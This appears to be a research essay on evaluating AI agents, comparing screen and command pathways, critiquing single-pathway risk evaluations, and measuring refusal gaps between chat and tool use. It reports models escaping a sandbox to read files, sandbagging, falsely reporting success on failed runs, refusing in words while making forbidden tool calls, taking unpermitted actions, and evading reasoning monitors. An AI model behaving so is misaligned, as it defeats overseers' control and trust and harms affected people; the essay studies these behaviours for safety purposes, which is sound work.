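Most of the improvement came from moving the model to a harness that runs code directly. Evolution added only two tasks to the starter set's score, and the two other searches that Agashe and colleagues ran added none. On a test of scientific software, the evolved functions raised the score from 55.03% to 58.58%, a gain of six tasks out of 169 that could also be due to chance.

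### Why an interface suits one model and not another

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 15.7% of OSWorld 2.0 with shell commands alone, and Qwen3.8-27B completed almost exactly the same share with code and no prepared functions. On screen, Claude completed 20.6% and Qwen 5.56%. The comparison is rough because the harnesses differed, but Qwen's low screen score probably reflects weak screen skills more than an inability to work out what the tasks required.

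Models also differ in how they use what an interface offers. Codex could have written long robot programs, but its programs averaged 0.9 actions, compared with 3.3 for Claude Code. Programs raised Codex's success rate by only 2.7 points.

Models that use software differently make different mistakes. In the OSWorld 2.0 study, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between these and the screen. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval recorded in another application. A command that edits rows safely would have helped GPT-5.5 but would not have prevented Claude's mistake.

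For a small model, an interface may also need to be easy to learn. Bai and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 300 example runs for each of the 12 fixed interfaces. With one action per reply, copies that named a target or a whole skill succeeded in 35% to 47% of runs, while copies that specified movements succeeded in 13% to 21%. Using programs lowered the small model's average success rate from 29.6% to 25.1%, although programs had helped Claude Code a lot.

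### Skills that models have but don't use

Claude's use of VS Code's rename feature after a hint is a small example of an unused skill. *RUIBench* provides a larger one. Codex reported success in 70.9% of its failed runs, usually without looking at the result again. When Bai and colleagues later gave the final images from such runs to a fresh copy of the same model, it recognised 80.9% of the failures. The model could evidently spot many failures that it had missed while working, though the result would be less impressive if the fresh copy also rejected many successful runs.

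More reasoning can also bring out a skill that a model already has. On one set of 125 *TuringSpace* puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.4% at its highest. Only the setting changed, so Sonnet already had the skills to solve many of the puzzles it failed at the lowest setting. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved between 29.6% and 33.6% at every setting, as would be expected if it lacked the skills, though a different prompt might still have helped.

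Models don't always use what they work out in their reasoning. Ding and colleagues studied 293 failed attempts by three models with downloadable weights. The models questioned their central mistake in 89.4% of these attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts, a model worked out all or most of the right solution, but in 36 of those it went back to its original mistake. One model correctly calculated where a falling block would land, then submitted its first guess. Another model classified the attempts, and an author who checked 50 of them agreed with 92% of the labels.

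Something similar happens when a model reads mathematics from a picture. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) gave models the same problems as typed text and as images of that text, and every model did worse with the images. An analysis of one model's wrong answers to the images found that it had read the text correctly in 92% of them. Poor reading therefore can't explain most of these errors, but the 92% doesn't measure how often the image format caused them, because some of the problems were presumably too hard for the model in either form.

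The best models' remaining errors on *Humanity's First Exam* also seem to come more from inconsistency than inability. The top five scored 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be correct every time and on close variants of each question. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, particularly on questions with few plausible answers.

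Telling an agent how to use the software often helps very little. Wu and colleagues gave four models the official documentation for each application. One improved by 1.4 points, and the other three got worse by 1.1 to 1.9. In the 440-task study, step-by-step directions also had almost no effect on GPT-5.4's success on screen. Hints help when an agent has overlooked something it can do, but most of these agents apparently had other problems.

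Training produces much larger gains. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 55,000 solved puzzles, and its score rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. They didn't change the part of the model that processes images, so some of the visual information it needed must already have been getting through. The model also improved from 50.5% to 60.4% on questions about videos of real rooms, so it had learned more than the puzzle format. These gains are harder to interpret, though, because 55,000 examples are enough to teach a new skill.

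The robot training used far fewer examples. After training on 300 runs, Qwen3.5-4B went from 0% to 46.7% with one hand position per reply. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, this improvement after so little training suggests that the model already had much of the ability. But the examples showed complete solutions, probably to other layouts of the same tasks, so the model could have learned the tasks as well as the commands.

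### How far the explanations can be told apart

An interface limit is the easiest of the three explanations to confirm when an operation is missing altogether, because anyone can read the list of commands. It's harder to confirm when the interface offers the operation in an awkward form. Suppose an agent needs 50 clicks for a task and a new command cuts that to 5 steps. At 95% reliability per step, its success rate rises from 8% to 77%. The gap comes from combining a clumsy interface with a model that isn't reliable enough for 50 clicks. Similarly, Claude Code's 45.3% came from combining that agent with single fixed-size movements, while Codex scored 72.0% with the same commands.

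Giving a model the answer to one step can help locate a missing skill, but it may also introduce new problems. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested whether models failed at a visual learning task because they misread the images or because they reasoned badly. When the researchers replaced the images with correct written descriptions, Qwen3-VL 2B's score fell from 53.0% to 46.0%. The descriptions should have removed any errors in reading the images, but the new format evidently caused other errors. Giving a screen agent exact coordinates could have a similar effect.

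A hint can show that a model already had a skill, provided the hint doesn't do the task for it. Telling Claude that a rename feature exists is a fair hint, but spelling out every consequence of a visual edit is not, because Claude no longer has to work them out. Allowing extra attempts or raising the reasoning setting is a cleaner test, since neither adds information about the task.

A missing skill is the hardest cause to establish. The strongest evidence would be a model that keeps failing, even with hints, more reasoning and repeated attempts, through an interface that works for people and other models. Gemini 3.8 Flash comes fairly close to this standard on the *TuringSpace* puzzles. Most other failures in these studies have more than one plausible cause, and fixing one often exposes another, as happened when Zhou and colleagues completed the skill layer.

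The causes also differ in how quickly they can be fixed. A programmer can write a missing command in an afternoon, and a higher reasoning setting takes effect at once, but fixing a missing skill usually requires more training or a new model.

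## What a risk evaluation misses when it tests one pathway

Someone who wants to misuse a model can switch to another pathway, write a missing command, or turn up the reasoning setting. So a low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if no easy change like these would raise it.

AI companies run *agentic risk evaluations* to find out whether a model acting as an agent could cause or assist serious harm. The argument against relying on a single pathway in these tests goes like this:

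1. Many risk evaluations test a model through only one pathway.
2. A model's success rate can differ a great deal between pathways.
3. A person misusing the model, or the model acting on its own, may take a pathway that nobody tested.
4. A score from one pathway can therefore misstate the risk.

The premises do show that a score can mislead, but the score may still be accurate, or its error may be too small to change anyone's decision.

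### What current tests measure

Developers publish many of their results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 both came out in September and cover biology, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. The table sorts these tests by pathway, with a dash where the published descriptions mention no such test.

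| Tester and subject | Questions to answer | Agents using commands or code | Agents using a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Four sets on laboratory troubleshooting | Predictions from biological data, some with Python | – |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | – | Six benchmarks, and supervised attacks on real software | – |
| OpenAI, AI research | – | Debugging experiments, optimising code, training models | – |
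| Anthropic, biology | Virology questions with images | Long virology tasks, predictions from biological data | – |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | – | Four benchmarks | – |
| Anthropic, AI research | – | Finding the causes of real engineering problems | – |
| METR, AI research | A set of conceptual arguments | Open-ended research, training a small model | – |
| UK AISI, monitoring | Four tests without agents | Not completed | – |

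Some risk evaluations test more than one pathway. Biology tests combine questions with coding tasks, and Anthropic also has experts work with the model on hypothetical plans and rate how much it helped. For AI research, Anthropic relies mostly on its staff's experience of using the model every day. But cybersecurity tests consist almost entirely of commands and code. The table shows no tests in any domain where the model works through a screen.

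The companies already have the equipment to test a dangerous task on screen, because they test screen use for other purposes. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes computer-use tests for malicious requests, for resistance to instructions hidden in web pages and files, and for ordinary office work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise covers misuse both in Claude Code and on screen. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 seems to keep the same arrangement, judging by Mowshowitz's chapter-by-chapter commentary in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI treats screen skill as a selling point. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (probably a partial score), taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75.

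Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) organises its assessments by four types of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. These categories don't indicate which pathway a test uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains "pathway-specific risk assessments", but "pathway" there means a way a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, not the interface it works through.

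Some developers have tested much less. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an industry survey, lists a developer whose biology and chemistry tests consisted of four knowledge benchmarks. One was the virology test that Anthropic uses, but without its images.

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows how a narrow test limits what the tester can conclude. Astra followed restrictions on what to write in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and this ability might help it hide something from a monitor. But AISI did not manage to complete any monitoring tests with Astra working as an agent, and it made no claim about whether the model would evade monitors in practice. AISI also saw early signs that Astra's reasoning becomes harder to follow in the later turns of a long run, which a single-turn test can't detect.

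### Do scores on dangerous tasks depend on the pathway?

The matched comparisons of desktop work and programming found large gaps between pathways, but all of them used harmless tasks. Dangerous work probably has similar gaps, since finding a button or a command takes the same skill whatever the purpose. There is little direct evidence, though, and most of it concerns tools and harnesses more than pathways.

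Changing the harness alone can change a score as much as changing the pathway. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 66% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an enhanced one on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. That 34-point difference is about the same as the gap between GPT-5.4's scores with the screen and with commands in the 440-task study.

In biology, question sets and agentic tasks can lead to different conclusions about whether a new model is more capable than the old one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Astra scored 65.9% on one set of questions and 61.6% on another, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5% and 67.6%. But when the models worked as agents to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance and Sol only 69%. Anyone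 who had run only those two question sets would have concluded that Astra was no improvement. The comparison is limited because the questions and agentic tasks covered different content, and there were only six agentic tasks. Results also varied between question sets, since Astra set a record in SecureBio's testing on a third one.

Anthropic came closest to testing one dangerous skill in several ways. Working with Dyno Therapeutics, it asked models to predict which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble properly, a small and necessary part of designing viruses. Each model made eight attempts, of up to 24 hours each, under each of five conditions. In one condition, the model had only its own reasoning and standard programming libraries. In another, it also had a ready-made AI model of proteins. In the remaining three, it had to train its own protein model on public data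 it was given.

Claude Mythos 5.1 scored highest of the models tested when it relied on its own reasoning and with one of the three sets of training data. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better with the other two sets, so the ranking of the models depended on the resources they had. However, all five conditions involved code, so this was a test of different resources within one pathway.

In OpenAI's version of the same task, the model gets 5,000 labelled examples, Python and web search. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, below OpenAI's warning level of 0.600, while Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's warning level using reasoning alone. The two companies used different measures and set different levels, so these results don't establish which model is better at biology, but they show how much a finding of "below the threshold" depends on the details of the test.

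### When either pathway will do, and when a task needs both

In the 440-task study, GPT-5.4 scored about 60% on screen and about 24% through commands. These scores can show how testing only one pathway leads to a wrong risk estimate. The size and even the direction of the error depend on how the task uses the two pathways.

Suppose first that either pathway will do. An actor who knows that the screen works better succeeds at least 60% of the time. One who can try both, and can tell when an attempt has failed, may do better still:

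P(at least one works) = 0.60 + 0.24 − P(both work).

If the model succeeds through commands only on tasks it can also complete through the screen, the overlap is 24% and the total it can complete by at least one pathway stays at 60%. If it never succeeds on the same task through both, the total is 84%. If successes on the two pathways are independent, the overlap is 0.60 × 0.24, or about 14%, and the total is about 70%.

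Now suppose the job has two steps, one possible only on screen and the other only through commands, with the same success rates as before. The actor needs both steps to succeed. If the successes are independent, that happens about 14% of the time. Depending on how they're correlated, it could happen as often as 24% of the time or never.

| What the task allows | Real success rate | Error from testing only the screen | Error from testing only commands |
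|---|---|---|---|
| Either pathway | 60–84% | 0–24 points too low | 36–60 points too low |
| Screen only | 60% | None | 36 points too low |
| Commands only | 24% | 36 points too high | None |
| Both, in sequence | 0–24% | 36–60 points too high | 0–24 points too high |

If either pathway is enough to complete a task, the model's real success rate is at least the higher of its two pathway scores, but if the task needs both, the rate is at most the lower one. A tester who has only one score and doesn't know which kind of task it is can't tell whether the risk is higher or lower than the score indicates.

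The minimum of 60% assumes that the actor chooses well, which agents don't always do. For example, StateAct's main agent did worse with direct control of the mouse than an agent limited to the screen.

The 14% figure for a chain also assumes one attempt at each step. If the actor can recognise failure and try each step up to five times, and the attempts are independent, the screen step succeeds 99% of the time and the command step 75%, so the whole job succeeds 74% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because repeated attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reason. Still, a weak step provides much less protection when failure has no consequences than when a single mistake sets off an alarm.

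A person can also take over the step that a model does badly. If someone clicks through the screen step, the chance of success rises from 14% to 24%, and if that person can do the command step instead, it rises to 60%. A model acting without human help must do both steps itself. The same one-pathway score may therefore underestimate the risk of misuse and overestimate the risk of autonomous action.

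### Which pathway would real harm take?

OpenAI expects misuse to mix pathways. In its cybersecurity threat analysis, it warns that a user could spread steps that look permissible over several sessions, accounts, products and tools, and combine them into something harmful. Anthropic similarly describes making biological weapons as a long process with many bottlenecks. That process is like the chain in the table above but has many more steps, several of them in a laboratory where no software pathway helps.

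Some software can be used only through a graphical interface. Old business programs may have no API, and a remote desktop may transmit only pictures of another computer's screen. If the factory's dashboard ran on a locked machine that an agent could reach only by remote desktop, the agent's score with commands would be irrelevant. Many servers have no graphical interface, so an agent has to use commands there.

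It's hard to know how often a model's ability to work on screen would matter for serious harm. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios include disrupting industrial control systems and a major intrusion into international finance. Staff in both settings presumably do much of their work on screen, but an attacker who has already broken into a computer might not need to.

Agents also find routes that their testers didn't plan. In one test, GPT-6 Astra was supposed to exploit a specific known software flaw. It failed, then got in using a different flaw it had learned about in training. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 used a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Neither model switched to using a screen, but both cases are evidence against the assumption that an agent will keep to the route its testers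 planned.

### Scores that are too low

Outside testers and OpenAI's own staff got different results from GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, a security company, ran 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a hardened version of a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. They ran it in Codex at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 helper agents but no expert advice. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release after another 12. The targets differed, so the harness and the effort may not explain the whole difference in results. But a company that had seen only Irregular's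 results might have placed the model a level lower.

Refusals can also pull a score down. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63.3% correctly, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. OpenAI then deliberately calculated the highest possible score by counting every refusal or evasive answer as correct, which gave 90%. SecureBio excludes refused questions instead, which would give about 86% here, so either adjustment moves the score above the warning level.

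A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. OpenAI tested this by telling models to underperform. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. On coding tasks, Sol didn't underperform when told to. A tester who compared the two pathways might have noticed that Sol's answers were suspiciously poor given its coding results. This check would be weaker for Astra, which could sandbag on both.

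### Scores that are too high

Question sets can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because they measure its knowledge and not the weaker abilities that the work also requires. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology test, where human experts averaged 22%. But Anthropic concluded that it couldn't stand in for a world-leading specialist, because it seldom had new ideas, misjudged practical obstacles and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

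An agentic test can contain help that the real world doesn't. In one of OpenAI's biology tasks, Astra had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. Some early versions of the model worked out that there was only one, because "single_true" appeared in the name of a setting on the test computer. A model given the same problem as a plain question couldn't have found that clue. The released version of Astra scored zero on the test, so the clue evidently didn't help it. OpenAI is retiring the test.

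Cybersecurity tests often supply materials that a real attacker might lack. ExploitBench gives the agent the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw and the later fix. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects it had memorized some of the older flaws in training. OpenAI built a second set of tests from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol.

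### Is it enough to test the strongest pathway?

A capable attacker will use whichever pathway works best, so testers could reasonably test only that one. This is mostly right for tasks where the pathways can replace each other, though the best score may still be somewhat too low, by at most what the other pathway would add. Once a model has crossed a threshold through one pathway, no result from another can undo that. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, OpenAI's top level for cybersecurity, through code alone, and poor results on screen would not have made it safer.

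It is hard to know which pathway is strongest. On ordinary desktop software, the 2024 results favoured commands, but by 2026 the same models often did better on screen. In Aggarwal and Welleck's most recent programming tests, models still did much better with commands. The strongest pathway also varies between models with the same tools. With the robot commands, the interface that worked worst for Claude Code was about average for Codex.

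A small trial can show which pathway works better when the gap is large. If testers run 20 tasks through each pathway and the true success rates are 60% and 24%, the better pathway will come out ahead about 99 times in 100. If the rates are 73% and 67%, as for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *OpenComputer*, it will come out ahead only about two times in three, but the other pathway's success rate is just six points lower. A small trial therefore guards well against the most serious mistakes, provided that the 20 tasks resemble the dangerous ones.

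Testing only the strongest pathway doesn't work for chains of steps, because the weakest step limits the whole chain. It also doesn't work when the actor can't use that pathway. A model that does best with commands might be a minor threat to a system that can be operated only through a screen, and the command score would exaggerate the danger.

A missing command may not be much of a barrier, because an attacker could have a model write it. In the 440-task study, GPT-5.5 did much better after writing the commands it lacked, though it had the tests' own verifiers to check them against. Testers therefore shouldn't trust a low score from a poor set of commands, and their evaluation should include the missing commands that attackers could build.

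Testing more pathways takes money and time. At about $72 per task, as in the StateAct study, running a screen agent on 108 tasks costs about $7,800, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. Time before a release is scarcer. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, and AISI cited limited time as a constraint on its work with Astra.

Testers may also have better uses for that time. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need harder tasks to do so. In the title of their November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If testers are already running out of problems that are hard for a model in its best pathway, adding harder ones is probably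 more useful than repeating the old ones on a screen.

Leaving out a pathway matters most when a model has stayed below a threshold that it could plausibly have crossed using that pathway. Few of the recent findings about the strongest models fit that description. OpenAI judged that Astra hadn't reached its High level for AI research, but the tests used code, which is how researchers mainly do that work. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 short of its upper biology threshold for reasons, such as a lack of new ideas, that letting it use a mouse wouldn't change. The concern is greater for weaker models and for graphical software. A tester who tried GPT-5.4 on a hazardous job in a program like those in the 440-task study, using only the ready-made commands, could easily have reported a 24% success rate on a job the model could do 60% of the time.

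### Guidance on getting a model's best performance

Published guidance on elicitation agrees with most of this in principle. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound and says that more prompting or training, longer runs or different scaffolding (another word for the harness) could bring out more capability. A new pathway usually comes with a new harness, so this warning usually applies to new pathways too.

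Anthropic says getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. Its results support this. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a zero. Better harnesses and prompts fixed some of the model's weaknesses in biology, but not its lack of ideas or gaps in knowledge.

Anthropic also used an earlier version of the model, without safety training, for much of this work because the released version often refuses. Anthropic suspects that the earlier version had somewhat worse scientific judgement, so using it to avoid refusals may have made the test less fair in another way.

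METR (2025) has published an example of a safety framework linked to the European Union's code of practice for AI. Its evaluation standards cover the team's qualifications, the resources it needs, the choice of suitable tests and how rigorously the team runs them. Whether a test is suitable depends partly on the pathway it uses. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* offers a way to choose a pathway, because it sets its thresholds by identifying "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and then the minimum capabilities that each requires. Testers could also note, for every stage of such a path, whether an actor could use commands, a screen or either. They would then know where one good score is enough and where they need to test each stage.

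Those notes would need regular updating, at least in cybersecurity. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that thresholds for extreme cyber risk are inherently difficult to set, because new weaknesses keep emerging while others get patched.

A tester who can't cover more pathways can make a narrower claim. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks to judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, and said it wasn't assessing the model's alignment or Anthropic's compliance with its own thresholds. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported a substantial improvement "on verifiable tasks", relying mainly on one model-training task and information from Anthropic. A cybersecurity result could be qualified in the same way, for example with "through commands, with source code available".

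## Whether a model refuses the same request in every pathway

A model may refuse a request in chat but carry it out when it has tools. Tests that cover only one pathway can therefore be misleading about a model's willingness, as they can about its ability.

A low score on a harmful task can mean that the model couldn't do it or that it declined to. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, measured the two separately. They gave agents openly malicious tasks, such as finding someone who makes fake passports and emailing an order. The tools were simulations that sent nothing to the outside world. If r is the share of tasks an agent refuses and a is its average score on the rest, its overall score should be about

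(1 − r) × a.

GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks and averaged 90.1% on the rest. Its overall score would have been 46.0% if every refusal had scored zero, but it was 48.4%. The other 2.4 points must have come from runs that counted as refusals, and the researchers note that agents sometimes refused only after using several tools. GPT-4o averaged 89.9% on harmless versions of the tasks, so refusal explains almost all of the drop in its score on the harmful ones. Llama 3.1 405B refused 91.2% of the harmful tasks but averaged only 33.2% on the rest, so it would have scored low even if it had refused nothing.

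### Refusing in words and refusing in action

Suppose a school's AI assistant can change grades, and a pupil asks it to raise one without a teacher's approval. The assistant *refuses in text* if its message declines the request. It *refuses in action* if it leaves the grade alone. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Leaves the grade alone | Changes the grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Message declines** | Refusal | Mismatch |
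| **Message doesn't decline** | No harm, for an unknown reason | Compliance |

In a *mismatch*, the model refuses a request in words but still makes the tool call. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a browser agent that submitted spam and then declined, in its final message, to submit it. A tester who read only that message would have recorded a refusal.

A model that neither declines a request nor acts on it may have asked a question or failed to find the right command. A score based only on actions counts this as safe, so a model that rarely uses tools can get a good safety score.

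### The same requests in chat and with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models with downloadable weights the same 384 harmful requests, once in chat and once with tools. The requests came from finance, healthcare, education and law, and the tools were for tasks such as transferring money or retrieving a patient's record. A program marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or tried to skip an approval. The calls weren't executed, so the test measured what the models attempted.

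The study's main measure is

D = (requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat).

The table gives D in the third column of figures. The first and last columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
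| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 14% |

Qwen3-14B refused about three-quarters of the requests in chat, but with tools it made an unsafe call for more than half of the requests it had refused. Its unsafe rate was only ten percentage points higher for requests it hadn't refused, so its chat refusals were a weak predictor of what it would do with tools. Llama's chat refusals were a better predictor, because it was about twice as likely to make an unsafe call when it hadn't refused in chat.

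Gupta and colleagues conclude that chat tests overestimate the safety of agents. That is clearly true of Qwen, but Mistral, Gemma and Command R made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. The two columns are only roughly comparable, because going along with a request in chat is different from making a forbidden call. Command R also called a tool for just 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, so its low unsafe rate comes partly from seldom using tools.

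D could have been inflated for two reasons. A model may answer differently when asked the same thing twice, so even two chat runs would probably disagree on some requests. A second chat run of each request would provide a baseline. The wording also differed between pathways, since the prompts with tools named the tools to use and the chat prompts didn't mention any.

*AgentHarm* includes a smaller comparison. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of their agent tasks as similar requests that a model could answer in chat:

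| Model | Refused as an agent | Refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% |

All four models refused more often in chat than as agents. The paper reports a sample of 76 tasks, but its percentages are consistent with 44. With 44 tasks, the gap is ten tasks for GPT-4o and three for each Claude model, too few to establish a difference for any single Claude model. In a second round, with prompts designed to get past refusals, Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent (90.9%) than in chat (72.7%), while the other three again refused more often in chat.

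### Saying no while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (February 2026) looked for mismatches within single runs. (An office-skills study mentioned earlier has the same name but is unrelated.) They tested six then-leading models with simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and employment, and collected 17,420 runs. About 13,500 runs involved harmful requests, and the rest involved legitimate ones for comparison. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used known tricks for getting past refusals, so plain requests would probably produce lower rates of harm.

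Each request ran with an ordinary system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and with one that added safety instructions. The table gives shares of the harmful runs.

| Model | No forbidden call, ordinary prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | Mismatch, ordinary prompt | Mismatch, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
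| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |

Mismatches were a minority of the failures. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 69% of runs. It also revealed personal data in its message in 46%, and it declined in words in only 21%. A low mismatch rate doesn't mean a model is safe, because a model that never declines can't produce a mismatch. DeepSeek made fewer forbidden calls with the safety prompt, but its mismatches rose from 4% to 7%.

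When a third prompt encouraged the models to use their tools, GPT-5.2 declined in words in 266 runs but also made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of the runs in which it declined in words.

Some of these mismatches are less alarming than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's message after its tool calls had finished, and counted a run as a mismatch only if that message revealed no personal data. A model could therefore have looked up the records, realised what they were and declined to pass them on. Opening the records is still a violation if the model had no right to do so, but it does less damage than handing them over.

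Much of the difference between models also comes from how often they used tools at all. Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs with the ordinary prompt, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. For every model, only 11% to 24% of the runs with at least one call had no forbidden calls. But in four of the six fields, any call to a tool that retrieved data counted as forbidden, so a model that used its tools for a harmful request had little chance of passing.

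### Misuse on screen

BrowserART (2024), an early study of whether models refuse harmful tasks on screen, tested a GPT-4o agent in a web browser. According to Cartagena and Teixeira, the agent attempted 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, though the same model refused those requests in chat. But people had rewritten the agent's prompts to get past its refusals, so that result doesn't measure the effect of the browser alone.

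Anthropic found something similar in more recent models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, describes a small pilot in which another AI model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The model playing the user could give Opus 4.6 a sandboxed computer with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. In one case, Opus 4.6 put detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon in an Excel spreadsheet. In another, it helped with the accounts of a group strongly implied to be a violent gang. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

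The pilot shows that these failures happen, but it has no published rates. The model playing the user could also adapt its approach as it went, so the requests on screen may have differed from those in text. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model repeats the finding without a further test, and its argument about risk leaves out deliberate misuse by people. The report also describes Opus 4.6 sometimes taking risky steps without permission, such as sending an email. Better instructions reduced this behaviour in coding but not on screen.

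Later system cards report how newer Claude models compare with older ones:

- In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 between two earlier models on tests of coding and computer-use safety.
- In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested.
- In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but handled single harmful requests in chat somewhat worse.

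A model's behaviour in chat can therefore get worse without a matching change on screen. But comparing models doesn't show whether the gap between screen and text has closed. To find out, Anthropic would have to give a newer model the same requests through both pathways.

### Why refusals might differ

One possible cause is that developers do most safety training on conversations. A model that has learned to write "I can't help with that" may not have learned to withhold a tool call. Anthropic similarly concluded from its pilot that its standard alignment training is probably less effective when a model works on screen. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate processes. They cite runs in which GPT-5.2 blanked out personal details in its message while passing the real ones to a tool.

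Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside their five models. In each, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in chat. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. It also predicted unsafe calls fairly well. In a randomly chosen pair of runs, one with an unsafe call and one without, the run with the unsafe call had the weaker pattern 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

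But when the researchers restored the signal to its strength in chat, only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls disappeared in four of the models, compared with 90% in Gemma. Most of the time, the model stopped calling tools instead of choosing a safer call. So the weaker signal seems to be at most part of the explanation.

Written instructions evidently influence models' decisions about tools, which also counts against a sharp separation between words and actions. Adding a paragraph of safety instructions to the system prompt raised GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%, and it helped the other five models too. To test the training explanation directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to refuse in conversations and another to refuse harmful tool calls, then test both copies in both pathways.

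The instructions that come with a harness may explain some of the gap. An agent's system prompt usually instructs it to complete tasks. The one in *AgentHarm* told agents to call all the necessary tools and not to ask the user questions. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal requests, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 48.9% to 82.6%, and Mistral Large 2's rose from 1.1% to 32.7%. GPT-4o could evidently recognise many of the harmful tasks it had been carrying out, but did not refuse them until instructed to.

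Naming the tools in a request seems to matter less. Cartagena and Teixeira tested requests with and without the tools' names and found a significant difference, of about 10 points, only for GPT-5.2. This result makes it less likely that tool names account for all of Qwen's gap, although Gupta and colleagues tested different models.

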